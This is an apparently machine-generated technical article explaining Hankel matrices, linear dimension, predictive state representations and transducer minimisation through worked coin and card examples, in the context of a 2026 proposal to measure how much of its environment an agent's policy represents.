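# Measuring how much of its environment a policy represents, using Hankel matrices

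## Histories, tests and the Hankel matrix

In AI research, an agent is broadly anything that takes actions and receives observations in return, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model working through a task. To act well, an agent usually has to keep track of its surroundings, but an outsider cannot read this tracking directly from its behaviour. A proposal from early 2026 tries to use linear algebra to determine, from behaviour alone, how much of the environment's structure an agent's internal model can hold.

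The proposal comes from research notes written in MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, and was online by March 2026. The method is to tabulate how an agent's possible futures depend on its possible pasts, do the same for the environment, and project the environment's table onto the agent's. The projection is supposed to be what the agent's implicit model can represent, and the remainder what it cannot. The notes report no test on neural networks, but the tables are Hankel matrices, which automata theorists have worked with for half a century.

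### Agent and environment

At each time step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy specifies the probability of each action given the history, and the environment specifies the probability of each observation given the history and the latest action. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats these as two channels over one interface, each with its own states, and defines the states by grouping histories according to what they predict.

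Usually, each observation gives the agent only partial information about the state of its environment. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its main parts are a set of hidden states, a rule for moving between them under each action, and a rule for producing observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also starts from the POMDP.

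Even an ideal observer who knew all these rules could only assign probabilities to the hidden states. Those probabilities make up the belief state. Once the belief state is known, the history adds nothing to any prediction. A model can also use a state with less information. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) requires only that the learned state distinguish histories that lead to different observable futures, not that it recover the hidden state or the belief about it.

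A test describes an observable future as a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow. Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) treats a history as a test that has already happened. Histories and tests are therefore the same kind of object, so one can join a history and a test into one longer sequence.

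### The table

Take any function f that assigns a number to every finite sequence. For an environment the natural choice is to let f(w) be the probability of the observations in w, given the actions in w. The Hankel matrix of f has a row for every past u and a column for every future v, and its entries are

H(u, v) = f(uv),

where uv is u followed by v. An entry therefore depends only on the joined sequence and not on where the cut falls.

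The table takes its name from an older, simpler kind of matrix. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hankel matrix* defines it as one whose entries are equal along each anti-diagonal, so that an entry depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers. The table has this form when the alphabet has a single symbol, because sequences then differ only in length. With more symbols, their order matters, and the table need not be symmetric.

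A coin is enough to show how it works. Someone picks a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely, and never swaps it. The observer sees tosses and does not know which coin it is. There are no choices to make, so a sequence is just a string of heads (H) and tails (T). Before any toss, heads has probability 0.5. Two heads in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, and heads followed by tails has probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16. For the empty sequence f is 1. The corner of the infinite table with the shortest pasts and futures looks like this:

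| Past \ future | empty | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The first entry in each row is the probability of that row's past, so dividing the row by it gives predictions conditional on that past. The heads row becomes 1, 0.68, 0.32, which means that after one head, the chance of another is 0.68. The belief state gives the same answer, since one head raises the observer's probability for the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Singh and colleagues call the rescaled table the system-dynamics matrix.

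### Rank

The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows that can be used to write all the others as weighted sums. In the coin's table, the top row is the sum of the two below it, and neither of those is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. This is also the number of hidden states.

Longer pasts and futures do not change this. The row for any past is a weighted sum of the same two lists, which give the probabilities of all futures under the heads-heavy coin and under the tails-heavy coin. The row for the past HT, for instance, is 0.16 times the top row, because one head and one tail cancel and leave the observer's beliefs about the coin unchanged. Rescaling rows does not change the rank either, so the Hankel matrix and the system-dynamics matrix have the same rank, which Singh and colleagues call the linear dimension of the system.

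A coin known to be fair gives the rows (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Each row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. Past flips give no information about future flips, and the single dimension represents only the probability of the past flips.

The rank can be lower than the number of hidden states but never higher. Suppose the hidden fact is whether a fair coin came from a red box or a blue one. There are two hidden states, but the rank is 1 because the tosses are the same either way. The table reflects only distinctions with observable consequences. *Hankel Submatrices with Bounded Word Length* (2026) proves that the rank is at most d for stochastic automata with d states, and at most d² for quantum automata with a d-dimensional state. The rank therefore counts linear coordinates, and "states" is a loose name for them.

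### Singular values and projection

A row that is almost a combination of the others adds as much to the rank as a row that is nothing like them. The singular value decomposition gives more detail. It writes a table as a sum of modes, each made of a list of weights on pasts, a list of weights on futures, and a positive number, the singular value, for the mode's size. Treated as vectors, the lists all have length one, and the past lists of different modes are at right angles to each other, as are the future lists. The rank is the number of modes.

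The three-by-three coin table has singular values 1.5, 0.18 and 0, the last because the table has rank 2. The mode with singular value 1.5, the fair-coin mode, weights the empty sequence, H and T in the proportions 2 : 1 : 1, for both pasts and futures. Multiplied out, it gives exactly the fair coin's table. The mode with singular value 0.18, the bias mode, contains everything that can be learned about the coin by tossing it. It puts zero weight on the empty sequence and opposite weights on H and T. It adds 0.09 where the past and future tosses agree and subtracts 0.09 where they differ, so that 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09 and 0.16 = 0.25 − 0.09.

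Dropping the smaller modes gives a lower-rank approximation, and Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that no other table of that rank is closer to the original. For the secretly biased coin, the best rank-1 approximation is the table for a fair coin. Its error, measured as the largest singular value of the omitted part, is 0.18.

The other tool is orthogonal projection, which takes a list of numbers and finds the nearest list that can be built from a given set of directions. The remainder is at right angles to all of those directions, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the projection and the remainder add up to the squared length of the original. For example, the column for the future H is (0.5, 0.34, 0.16). Suppose the only available feature of the past is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which someone who believes the coin is fair would use. The projection is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the remainder is (0, 0.09,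 −0.09). Their squared lengths are 0.375 and 0.0162, which add up to 0.3912. Projecting every column this way splits the table into the fair-coin mode and the bias mode. The 2026 proposal uses the same operation with features of history taken from an agent's policy.

The coin also shows why the sizes of modes need careful interpretation. The bias mode accounts for only 1.4% of the table's total squared size (0.0324 out of 2.2824), although it contains everything there is to learn. This percentage also depends on which pasts and futures the table includes. The full infinite table has singular values of about 2.30 and 0.83, so the bias mode's share is 11.5%. The share is larger because the full table includes long runs of tosses, which distinguish the coins much better than single tosses do. Both tables have rank 2.

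An infinite table does not always have a singular value decomposition. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017), in *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization*, proved that for a function f of finite rank, the decomposition exists exactly when the sum of f squared over all sequences is finite. The biased coin meets this condition. A coin with heads on both sides does not, even though its rank is only 1, because every run of heads has probability 1 and the sum diverges. Any finite block of the table has a singular value decomposition, but using one requires choosing which block.

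### Why rank measures the smallest linear machine

A weighted automaton scores a sequence by multiplying matrices. It has a start vector, one square matrix per symbol and an end vector. To score HT, it multiplies the start vector by the matrix for H, then by the matrix for T, then by the end vector. The number of coordinates in each vector is the automaton's size, or its number of states. Hidden Markov models and many other sequence models fit this form.

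For the coin, a weighted automaton with two states is enough. The start vector is (0.5, 0.5), the end vector is (1, 1), the matrix for H multiplies the two coordinates by 0.8 and 0.2, and the matrix for T multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.8. In general, some weighted automaton computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and the smallest such automaton has exactly as many states as the rank. The coin's Hankel matrix has rank 2, so one state is not enough. The usual references for this theorem are Carlyle and Paz, *Realizations by stochastic finite automata* (1971), and Fliess, *Matrices de Hankel* (1974). The one-symbol case goes back to an older theorem of Kronecker's about rational functions.

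Half of the proof is a matter of cutting the computation in two. Stop the automaton after the past u and write down its vector. Then, for the future v, work backwards from the end vector. The score of uv is the product of the two, entry by entry and summed. In the coin's case:

| Sequence | As a past | As a future |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| H | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| T | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |

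Heads followed by heads gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34, as expected. The Hankel matrix is therefore a tall matrix of past vectors times a wide matrix of future vectors. Because these vectors have only two coordinates, its rank is at most 2. In the same way, a model with n states gives a matrix of rank at most n. The past vectors here are unnormalized belief states. Dividing (0.4, 0.1) by its sum gives (0.8, 0.2), the observer's belief after one head.

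Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob*, recast this as a communication problem. Alice holds the past, Bob holds the future, and together they must compute f of the joined sequence using a fixed number of messages, however long the sequence is. They may send numbers and add and multiply the ones they receive, but they cannot read them. Without that restriction, Alice could encode the entire past in the digits of one number, and the limit on messages would be meaningless. With it, they can compute exactly the functions that weighted automata compute. This is surprising because the rules allow several rounds of messages and products of products. These reduce to one list from Alice, one list from Bob, and a sum of products because the answer must be the same wherever the sequence is cut.

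The other half of the theorem shows how to build an automaton from the table, and Games automata play's *Fliess' theorem for minimising weighted automata* gives a short version of the argument. The states are a set of rows chosen so that every other row is a weighted sum of them. Adding one symbol to the past of a chosen row gives another row of the table, which is also a weighted sum of the chosen rows. The weights in these sums are the entries of that symbol's matrix. The rows for the empty past and H are enough for the coin. Adding H to the empty past gives the row for H. Adding H to the past H gives the row for HH, which equals the row for H minus 0.16 times the row for the empty past. This gives the correct probabilities for two heads, 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, and for three, 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.26.

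There are now two automata of size 2 for the same coin. In one, the coordinates are probabilities of hidden states. The other has negative weights and no hidden coins. Any two smallest automata for the same function differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, so behaviour determines a space of features but not its axes. The singular value decomposition is a standard way to choose them. Balle and colleagues split each singular value evenly between the past side and the future side and showed that the result is always a smallest automaton for f. Splitting the small coin table this way gives the empty past the coordinates (1, 0), heads (0.5, 0.3) and tails (0.5, −0.3). The first coordinate is the probability of the past, and the second measures how strongly the past favours one coin over the other.

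The Hankel matrix is infinite, but a finite part of it can be enough. If a finite block has the same rank as the whole matrix, and its pasts include every prefix of each past, then the block and its one-symbol extensions determine the automaton completely. We can fill in the block without looking inside the system. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, did this by feeding sequences to trained recurrent neural networks and recording the outputs. However, we rarely know the full rank in advance, and a block that is too small gives only a lower bound on it.

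### What "linear" leaves out

The theorem applies only to linear machines, and this restriction matters even in simple cases. Li, Rabusseau and Precup (2017) point out in *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* that squaring a function can raise its rank, even though anyone who can compute the function can also square the result. Squaring every probability in the coin example raises the rank from 2 to 3.

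A more ordinary example is a coin whose bias may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The probability of n heads in a row is then 1/(n + 1). In the rows and columns for runs of heads, the entries on successive anti-diagonals are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This is the Hilbert matrix, which has infinite rank, so no finite weighted automaton reproduces this coin. Yet an observer needs to remember only two whole numbers, the counts of heads and tails so far. After h heads and t tails, the chance that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Computing this requires a division, which neither a weighted automaton nor Alice and Bob can perform.

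*Fruit of Preterition*, a companion note to the 2026 proposal, was generated by Claude and not fully vetted, according to its author. The strongest results hold for linear systems, but neural networks are nonlinear, and the note describes extending the guarantees as the central mathematical challenge. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that an agent needs a large memory. For example, the coin with the unknown bias has infinite rank, but two counters are enough to predict it.

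## Theory: the smallest model of the environment

The observer in the previous section's coin example took no actions. An agent's actions affect what it sees, so the table needs a rule for handling them. With that rule, the table's rank is one measure of how small a model of the environment can be. Two other measures are also reasonable, and the three can differ greatly.

### Actions as conditions

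Suppose the observer now has two actions. "Toss" flips the coin and shows heads or tails. "Swap" shows nothing but switches the coin to the other bias, so a heads-heavy coin becomes tails-heavy and vice versa. At the start, both biases are still equally likely.

The table's entries are probabilities of observations given actions, so how likely anyone is to take those actions does not matter. Talvitie and Singh (2014), in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, write the prediction of a test after a history h as a product with one factor per step:

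p(a₁o₁…aₖoₖ | h) = Pr(o₁ | h, a₁) × Pr(o₂ | h a₁o₁, a₂) × … × Pr(oₖ | h a₁o₁…aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁, aₖ).

For two tosses that both land heads, this is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, as before. An agent that chooses between tossing and swapping at random, with equal probability, starts with two tosses a quarter of the time, so the joint probability of the actions and observations is 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.085. A table of joint probabilities would therefore change whenever the agent's policy changed, even if the environment stayed the same.

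Dividing the joint probability by the probability of the actions does not always fix this. Suppose an agent tosses once, then tosses again if it sees heads and swaps if it sees tails. Half of its runs contain two tosses, and 34% contain two heads. Dividing gives 0.68, but the correct entry is 0.34. The result is too high because the second toss is itself evidence that the first landed heads. The product avoids this error because each action enters only after the observations that came before it. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson et al., 2026) estimates the table by counting, so for the same reason it needs either a policy that ignores past observations or a reweighting of the data.

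### Core tests

Rescaling the rows as before gives the system-dynamics matrix. Here is a small part of it for the coin with two actions:

| History \ test | swap | toss heads | toss tails | swap, toss heads | toss heads twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| heads | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| tails | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| heads, then swap | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

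Singh and colleagues regard the full matrix as the system itself rather than a model of it, since it requires little beyond discrete time and finite sets of actions and observations. Its first row determines all the others, because the prediction of a test t after a history h is p(ht)/p(h), and the first row contains both numbers.

A model has to compress the matrix. If the rank is k, every column is a weighted sum of the same k columns. The tests that label those k columns are the core tests, and their predictions after a history make up the predictive state. Each column's weights are the same in every row, so these k predictions determine the predictions of all other tests after any history. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced these predictive state representations in 2001 by converting POMDPs into them, but the derivation from the matrix does not use hidden states.

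For the coin, k is 2, and "swap" and "toss heads" can serve as core tests. A swap always shows nothing, so its prediction is 1. If p is the chance of heads on a toss, the predictive state is (1, p), and the last three columns of the table are 1 − p, 1 − p and p − 0.16. "Toss heads" and "toss tails" would also work as core tests, but "toss tails" and "swap, toss heads" would not, because their columns are identical.

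### Updating the state

Suppose the agent takes action a and sees observation o. The new prediction of a core test q is the old prediction of the longer test aoq, divided by the old prediction of ao. Both are weighted sums of the old core predictions. Singh and colleagues put the weights for all the tests aoq into a matrix M and the weights for ao into a vector m, both specific to that action and observation. The update is then

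new state = (old state × M) / (old state · m).

The numerator is linear in the old state. The denominator is the probability of the latest observation, and dividing by it conditions the new predictions on that observation.

In the coin's case, the numerator takes (1, p) to these values:

| Action and observation | Result before dividing |
|---|---|
| toss, heads | (p, p − 0.16) |
| toss, tails | (1 − p, 0.16) |
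| swap, nothing | (1, 1 − p) |

The first coordinate is the probability of the observation, and the second is the probability of that observation followed by heads on the next toss. The number 0.16 appears because a coin with bias c lands heads twice with probability c², which equals c − 0.16 when c is 0.8 or 0.2. Tails followed by heads has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for either coin.

Starting from p = 0.5, heads gives (0.5, 0.34), and dividing by 0.5 gives p = 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, which agrees with the belief calculation in the previous section. A second head gives p = 0.52/0.68, or about 0.76. If a swap follows the first head instead, p becomes 0.32, and tails after that gives 0.16/0.68, or about 0.24. Heads before a swap and tails after it are evidence for the same current bias, so the tails moves p further from 0.5. At p = 0.8 the observer is certain which bias the coin has, and another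 head does not change p.

The divisions can also be left until the end. Starting from (1, 0.5), the vector becomes (0.5, 0.34) after heads, (0.5, 0.16) after the swap, and (0.16, 0.08) after the second heads. The first coordinate of the last vector, 0.16, is the probability of the whole sequence. Without the divisions, the model is a weighted automaton with one matrix for each pair of an action and an observation.

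Some of the weights are negative, such as the −0.16 in the update for heads. A POMDP's matrices contain probabilities, which cannot be negative, and Singh and colleagues give this as the main reason predictive states can model more systems than POMDPs can. Writing the coin's state as a belief about the two biases removes the negative weights, but some other systems cannot be rewritten without them.

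### When merging states is not enough

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how small a simulated environment can be without an AI agent under test being able to distinguish it from the full one. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives its sensory signals from a computer and cannot tell. Only the probability of each sequence of observations under each sequence of actions matters to such an agent. The paper calls these probabilities the interface. Models with very different internal states can have the same interface.

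The models are transducers. A transducer has a set of states and, given its current state and an action, jointly samples an observation and the next state. POMDPs are a special case.

The usual way to shrink a transducer is to merge states that behave alike, which is called bisimulation. Two states belong in the same group if, under every action, they have the same chances of producing each observation and moving to each group. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that can shuffle a pack of cards or move the top card to the bottom, and that sees only the colour of the top card. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Merging orders that have the same pattern of red and black reduces the number of states to about 5 × 10¹⁴, and the robot cannot distinguish this smaller model from the full one.

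Merging can leave some redundancy. Suppose the model of the coin has a third hidden state, "not yet picked", in which the first action picks one of the two biases at random. This state's prediction for every test is the average of the other two states' predictions. No two states make the same predictions, so merging removes nothing, although two states would be enough.

To detect this kind of redundancy, Rosas and colleagues write each state's predictions for all tests as a row. Merging can only combine states with equal rows. They call the number of linearly independent rows the canonical dimension of the transducer, and tests no longer than the number of states are enough to find it. Here the canonical dimension is 2, although the model has three states.

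They also state that if the canonical dimension equals the number of states, no smaller transducer has the same interface. This also requires that histories can lead to that many independent beliefs. If the coin always starts heads-heavy and the agent cannot swap it, a model with one state for each bias still has canonical dimension 2, but one state is enough. The linear dimension, which is the rank of the whole system-dynamics matrix, accounts for both conditions.

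### Negative probabilities

Even the smallest ordinary transducer can have more states than the linear dimension, and a card game shows why. Each card is red or black, and high or low. The player sees a card, the dealer turns it face down, and the player asks for either its colour or its size. The observation is the true answer together with the next card, which is equally likely to be any of the four kinds. The first card is red and high.

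Three numbers give every prediction: the constant 1, the chance of the answer "red" if the player asks for the colour, and the chance of "high" if the player asks for the size. The linear dimension is therefore 3. (If the player could ask both questions about the same card, it would be 4.)

But three ordinary states are too few. Each state would have its own chance of "red" and chance of "high", and we can plot these two numbers as a point in a square. A belief over three states is a weighted average of three such points, so it lies inside a triangle. The four kinds of card are the corners of the square, and no triangle inside the square contains all four, so the game needs four states.

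Rosas and colleagues get round this with generalised transducers, whose state weights and matrices may contain negative numbers. Only the final probabilities of observations have to be correct. A generalised transducer with redundant states can always be made smaller by taking a singular value decomposition of the table of predictions, keeping the directions with non-zero singular values, and rewriting the matrices in those coordinates. For ordinary transducers, Rosas and colleagues knew of no general algorithm that finds the smallest one directly, even when that transducer has as few states as the canonical dimension.

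In the card game, a generalised transducer can keep just the states for high red, low red and low black. A high black card then has the weights 1, −1 and 1. These add up to 1 and give the right answers, since the chance of "red" is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the chance of "high" is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. But the weight of −1 on low red cannot be read as a degree of belief. One also cannot draw the card's kind at random from these weights, so one cannot simulate a sequence of cards. One can still simulate the observations, because they have ordinary probabilities. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

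Core tests avoid part of this problem. Written as (1, chance of "red", chance of "high"), the high black card is (1, 0, 1), and every coordinate is the probability of an answer the player could get. The negative numbers now appear in the weights that turn these coordinates into other predictions. The coordinates describe what the card would show, so the reader no longer has a description of the card itself.

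In other systems the gap is infinite. Singh and colleagues cite an example by Jaeger (1998) that has no actions and a linear dimension of 3, but that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce.

Ordinary hidden states can also be misleading. Shaw and colleagues construct two POMDPs that move between their hidden states differently but give the same observation probabilities under every sequence of actions, so no amount of interaction could show which one is correct. The Hankel matrix also does not determine the coordinates, so recovering the POMDP's own coordinates takes further assumptions.

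Rosas and colleagues show that a model cannot always be run backwards to find out what led to a bad outcome. For example, if each observation repeats the agent's previous action, the reversed model would have to produce the observation before the action that determines it. In such cases, one can still use the full record of actions and observations to calculate how probable each starting state was.

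### Classes of history

An agent cannot see its environment's hidden states. It has only its history, and the simplest model it could maintain is a complete record of that history. This model always works, but it grows without limit. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

One can shrink it by merging histories that give the same predictions for every test. In the table above, "tails" and "heads, then swap" have the same row, and they also agree on all longer tests, so they belong to one class. These classes are the states of the epsilon-transducer, which *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) developed as the best predictive model of a system with inputs. The current class, the action and the observation together determine the next class.

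For the coin, the class is a whole number n that starts at 0. Heads adds one, tails subtracts one, and swap changes the sign. The odds that the coin is now heads-heavy are 4ⁿ to 1, which gives

p = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1).

Every whole number gives a different p, so there are infinitely many classes, even though the coin has two hidden states and a linear dimension of 2. All the classes lie on one line, between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. The epsilon-transducer has a separate state for each class, whereas the linear dimension depends only on how many coordinates are needed to locate the classes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* describes an epsilon-transducer as an idealised predictive state representation that uses all tests instead of a finite core set.

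An agent can need little memory even when there are infinitely many classes. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel with two hidden states, A and B. In A, it copies an input bit to the output, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it is equally likely to copy the bit and stay or to flip it and return to A. After a flipped bit, the observer knows that the channel is in A. After k copied bits in a row since the last flip, the probability of A has fallen to 1/(k + 1), so each k gives a separate class. Long runs of copies are rare, so the entropy of the classes, which measures how much the observer has to remember on average, is only about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two hidden states.

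Rosas and colleagues prove that the epsilon-transducer is the smallest predictive model, the kind an agent could maintain. A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history provides. Merging equivalent states turns every predictive model into the epsilon-transducer. Two perfect predictors with entirely different theories of their environment would therefore draw the same distinctions between histories, once redundant distinctions are removed. The coin's two-state model is not predictive, because knowing the actual bias gives more information about future tosses than any finite record of past ones.

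The linear dimension is never larger than the number of hidden states needed, as the previous section showed. That number is never larger than the number of classes, because the epsilon-transducer is an ordinary transducer.

| System | Linear dimension | Hidden states needed | Classes of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with toss and swap | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| Card game | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Copying and flipping channel | 2 | 2 | infinite |
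| Jaeger's example | 3 | infinite | infinite |

A nonlinear model can be smaller than all three. Singh and colleagues mention a k-bit register in which only the leftmost bit is visible, and the actions rotate the register left or right or flip the visible bit. A POMDP needs 2ᵏ states to model this register and a linear predictive state needs 2ᵏ core tests, but a nonlinear model can do it with k + 1 predictions, which for ten bits means 11 instead of 1,024.

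### Which predictions count

So far, a model had to predict every test correctly after every history, but few agents need that much. Talvitie and Singh use the example of Three Card Monte, a street game in which a dealer shows an ace, turns the cards over and keeps swapping them. A model that predicts everything must also predict which cards the dealer will swap next, which could require a large model of the dealer's mind. To win, the player only has to know where the ace is now. A model with three states, one for each position of the ace, is enough for this if it updates its state after each observed swap. It cannot simulate the game, because it assigns no probabilities to the dealer's moves.

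The agent's own behaviour can also reduce the number of classes needed. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* describes an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a random value, the other holds it, and each step gives a noisy reading. An agent that could hold the bit forever could collect unlimited readings of it, so there are infinitely many classes of history. The example adds a controller with three memory states, which resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. If we consider only the futures this controller can produce, five classes are enough, plus a single extra class for all the actions it would never take.

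## Theory: building a matrix from a policy

The 2026 proposal compares the environment's table with a second table that describes the agent. This second table is meant to be a "Hankel-like object" built from the policy's actions and observations, but the proposal does not define it. At least four kinds of table would fit: a table of the joint behaviour of agent and environment, of the policy's action probabilities, of the predictions implied by the agent's choices, or of the activations inside the agent. The choice matters because, for an agent that only keeps a running count, two of these tables have infinite rank and the other two can have rank 2.

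### The joint process

The easiest table to fill in comes from watching the agent at work. Its entry for a past u and a future v is the probability that the agent and the environment together produce uv. For a sequence w = a₁o₁…aₖoₖ, the chain rule of probability gives

J(w) = Pr(a₁) × Pr(o₁ | a₁) × Pr(a₂ | a₁o₁) × Pr(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …

The observation factors multiply to E(w), the environment's entry from the previous section. The action factors multiply to P(w), which depends only on the policy. Therefore

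J(w) = E(w) × P(w).

*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) splits the joint probability of states and actions in the same way. For the agent that chooses at random between tossing and swapping, two tosses that both land heads have E = 0.34 and P = 0.25, so their joint probability is 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.085, as found earlier.

The joint table is therefore the entry-by-entry product of the environment's table and the policy's. Its rank is the number of linear coordinates an onlooker needs to predict both what the agent does and what it sees. A record of ordinary behaviour is enough to estimate it.

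### The policy alone

The function P also has its own Hankel matrix, which describes only the agent. This matrix represents the policy as a machine that takes in observations and outputs action probabilities, like one of Rosas and colleagues' transducers with inputs and outputs exchanged. *Learning Predictive Representations from a History* (Wiewiora, 2005) proposed the rank of such a machine as a measure of a policy's complexity. Wiewiora's "a-tests" measure how likely the agent is to respond to a fixed sequence of future observations with a given sequence of actions.

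To fill in this table, a tester has to choose the observations and read the action probabilities. This is easy with a neural network that accepts any record as input, but harder with a robot, because someone has to set up what it sees.

Suppose an agent tosses with probability 0.7 and swaps with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever has happened before. Each step multiplies P by 0.7 or 0.3, so P(uv) = P(u) × P(v). Every row is therefore a multiple of the first, and the rank is 1. An agent that ignores its observations can still have a higher rank if it remembers its own actions. For example, an agent that alternates between tossing and swapping never uses an observation. But for the futures "empty", "toss" and "swap", its row is (1, 1, 0) at the start and (1, 0, 1) after a toss, so the rank is 2.

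The rank also depends on where the table divides past from future. For example, an agent that swaps after seeing tails and otherwise tosses has a reactive policy, meaning that it responds only to the latest observation. Wiewiora assigns rank 1 to any reactive policy, because an a-test begins with an observation and the agent's response to that observation is the same after every history. But the environment's tests begin with an action, so the policy's table must be divided just after an observation to match them. The past then includes the latest observation, which determines the next action, and the rank is 2.

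If an agent has a finite number of internal states, the rank is at most that number. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2009), in *Predictive Representations for Policy Gradient in POMDPs*, write such an agent's action probabilities as a weighted automaton, with one matrix for each observation-action pair. The rank can also be smaller than the number of states. In their toy example, a controller with three internal states moves at random into one of two of them, and each of those two has its own probabilities for the next action. An outside observer sees only the overall probabilities, so a predictive model of the policy needs just one row, the one for the empty history.

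A simple memory can also give an infinite rank. Suppose the agent keeps the count n from the previous section, which goes up with heads, down with tails and changes sign with a swap. It tosses if n is zero or more and swaps if n is negative. After m heads in a row, if every later toss lands tails, the agent swaps after exactly m + 1 tails. The future "k tails, then swap" therefore has an entry of 1 if k = m + 1 and 0 otherwise. These rows and columns form an infinite identity matrix, so the rank is infinite and the sharp threshold on n needs infinitely many linear coordinates, although the coin's own rank is 2.

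### What the joint table mixes

The product identity limits the rank of the joint table. If the environment's table has rank r, each entry is a sum of r terms, each the product of a number that depends only on the past and a number that depends only on the future. If the policy's table has rank s, each of its entries is a sum of s such terms. Multiplying the two sums gives r × s terms of the same form, so the joint rank is at most r × s. Wiewiora states this bound for a predictive state representation controlled by a policy of finite rank.

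The bound requires both ranks to use the same cut. With Wiewiora's rank of 1 for the reactive agent, the bound for the biased coin would be 2, which is too low because the joint rank is 4.

| Agent | Coin | Policy's rank | Environment's rank | Joint rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses or swaps at random | biased | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternates | fair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Swaps after tails, otherwise tosses | biased | 2 | 2 | 4 |
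| Always swaps | biased | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeps a count | biased | infinite | 2 | infinite |

The joint rank is 2 both for the random agent, which has no memory and faces a coin with something to learn, and for the alternating agent, which has a memory and faces a coin with nothing to learn. So we cannot tell from the joint rank alone whether the structure is in the agent or in the world.

Using the whole joint table does not solve this, because an agent that acts at random would appear to represent its environment perfectly. Each of the random agent's joint entries is the environment's entry multiplied by 0.5 for every step. After normalising, the joint table has exactly the same features of history as the environment, so projecting the environment onto them leaves no remainder. The joint table is therefore the wrong choice for the proposal's purpose, even though the phrase "action-observation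 sequences" fits it best.

The joint rank can also be lower than the bound. For example, the controller in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* resets a hidden bit and then holds it once or twice. The environment has rank 2 and the controller has rank 3, so the bound is 6, but the joint rank is 5. One dimension is missing because, just before a reset, the bit's value no longer affects anything that follows.

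### Predictions behind the choices

The policy's table contains only the knowledge that the agent acts on. If every toss earns the same reward, an agent has no reason to stop tossing, and its policy has rank 1 whether or not it has worked out the coin's bias. A tester could find out whether it has by offering it a bet on the next toss.

Doing this for many histories and tests gives a table of the agent's implied predictions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reduces prediction to bets between two options and shows that an agent with low regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) must have a memory that works like a predictive state. Building this table requires much more access than watching the agent, because the tester must be able to set new goals and return the agent to the same history many times. For this reason, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive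 World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the environment can restart. It also shows that getting close to the desired belief state is enough, which adds a small, bounded error and takes exponentially fewer samples than recreating the history exactly.

The rank of this table is the number of linear coordinates needed to describe the agent's predictions. An agent that treats the coin as fair makes the same predictions after every history, so its table has rank 1. An agent that tracks the coin perfectly has a table of rank 2. Rank does not measure accuracy, because an agent that wrongly takes the two possible biases to be 0.9 and 0.1, and reacts too strongly to every toss, also has a table of rank 2.

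The answers may also be inconsistent with each other. An agent might put the chance of heads at 0.5, the chance of another heads after that at 0.68, and the chance of two heads in a row at 0.3. The last number should be 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. A table of such answers is not the system-dynamics matrix of any possible environment, so the theorem about the smallest linear machine does not apply.

### Activations

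Someone with access to a neural network's activations can record them after each history instead of measuring behaviour. This gives a table with one row per history and one column per unit. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* looks for belief states in such activations.

This matrix of activations resembles what Shaw and colleagues call the "forward" matrix, the tall matrix of past vectors that is one of the two factors of a Hankel matrix. It is not itself a Hankel matrix, because its columns are not futures. The activations could replace the forward matrix if some fixed set of weights turned them into predictions.

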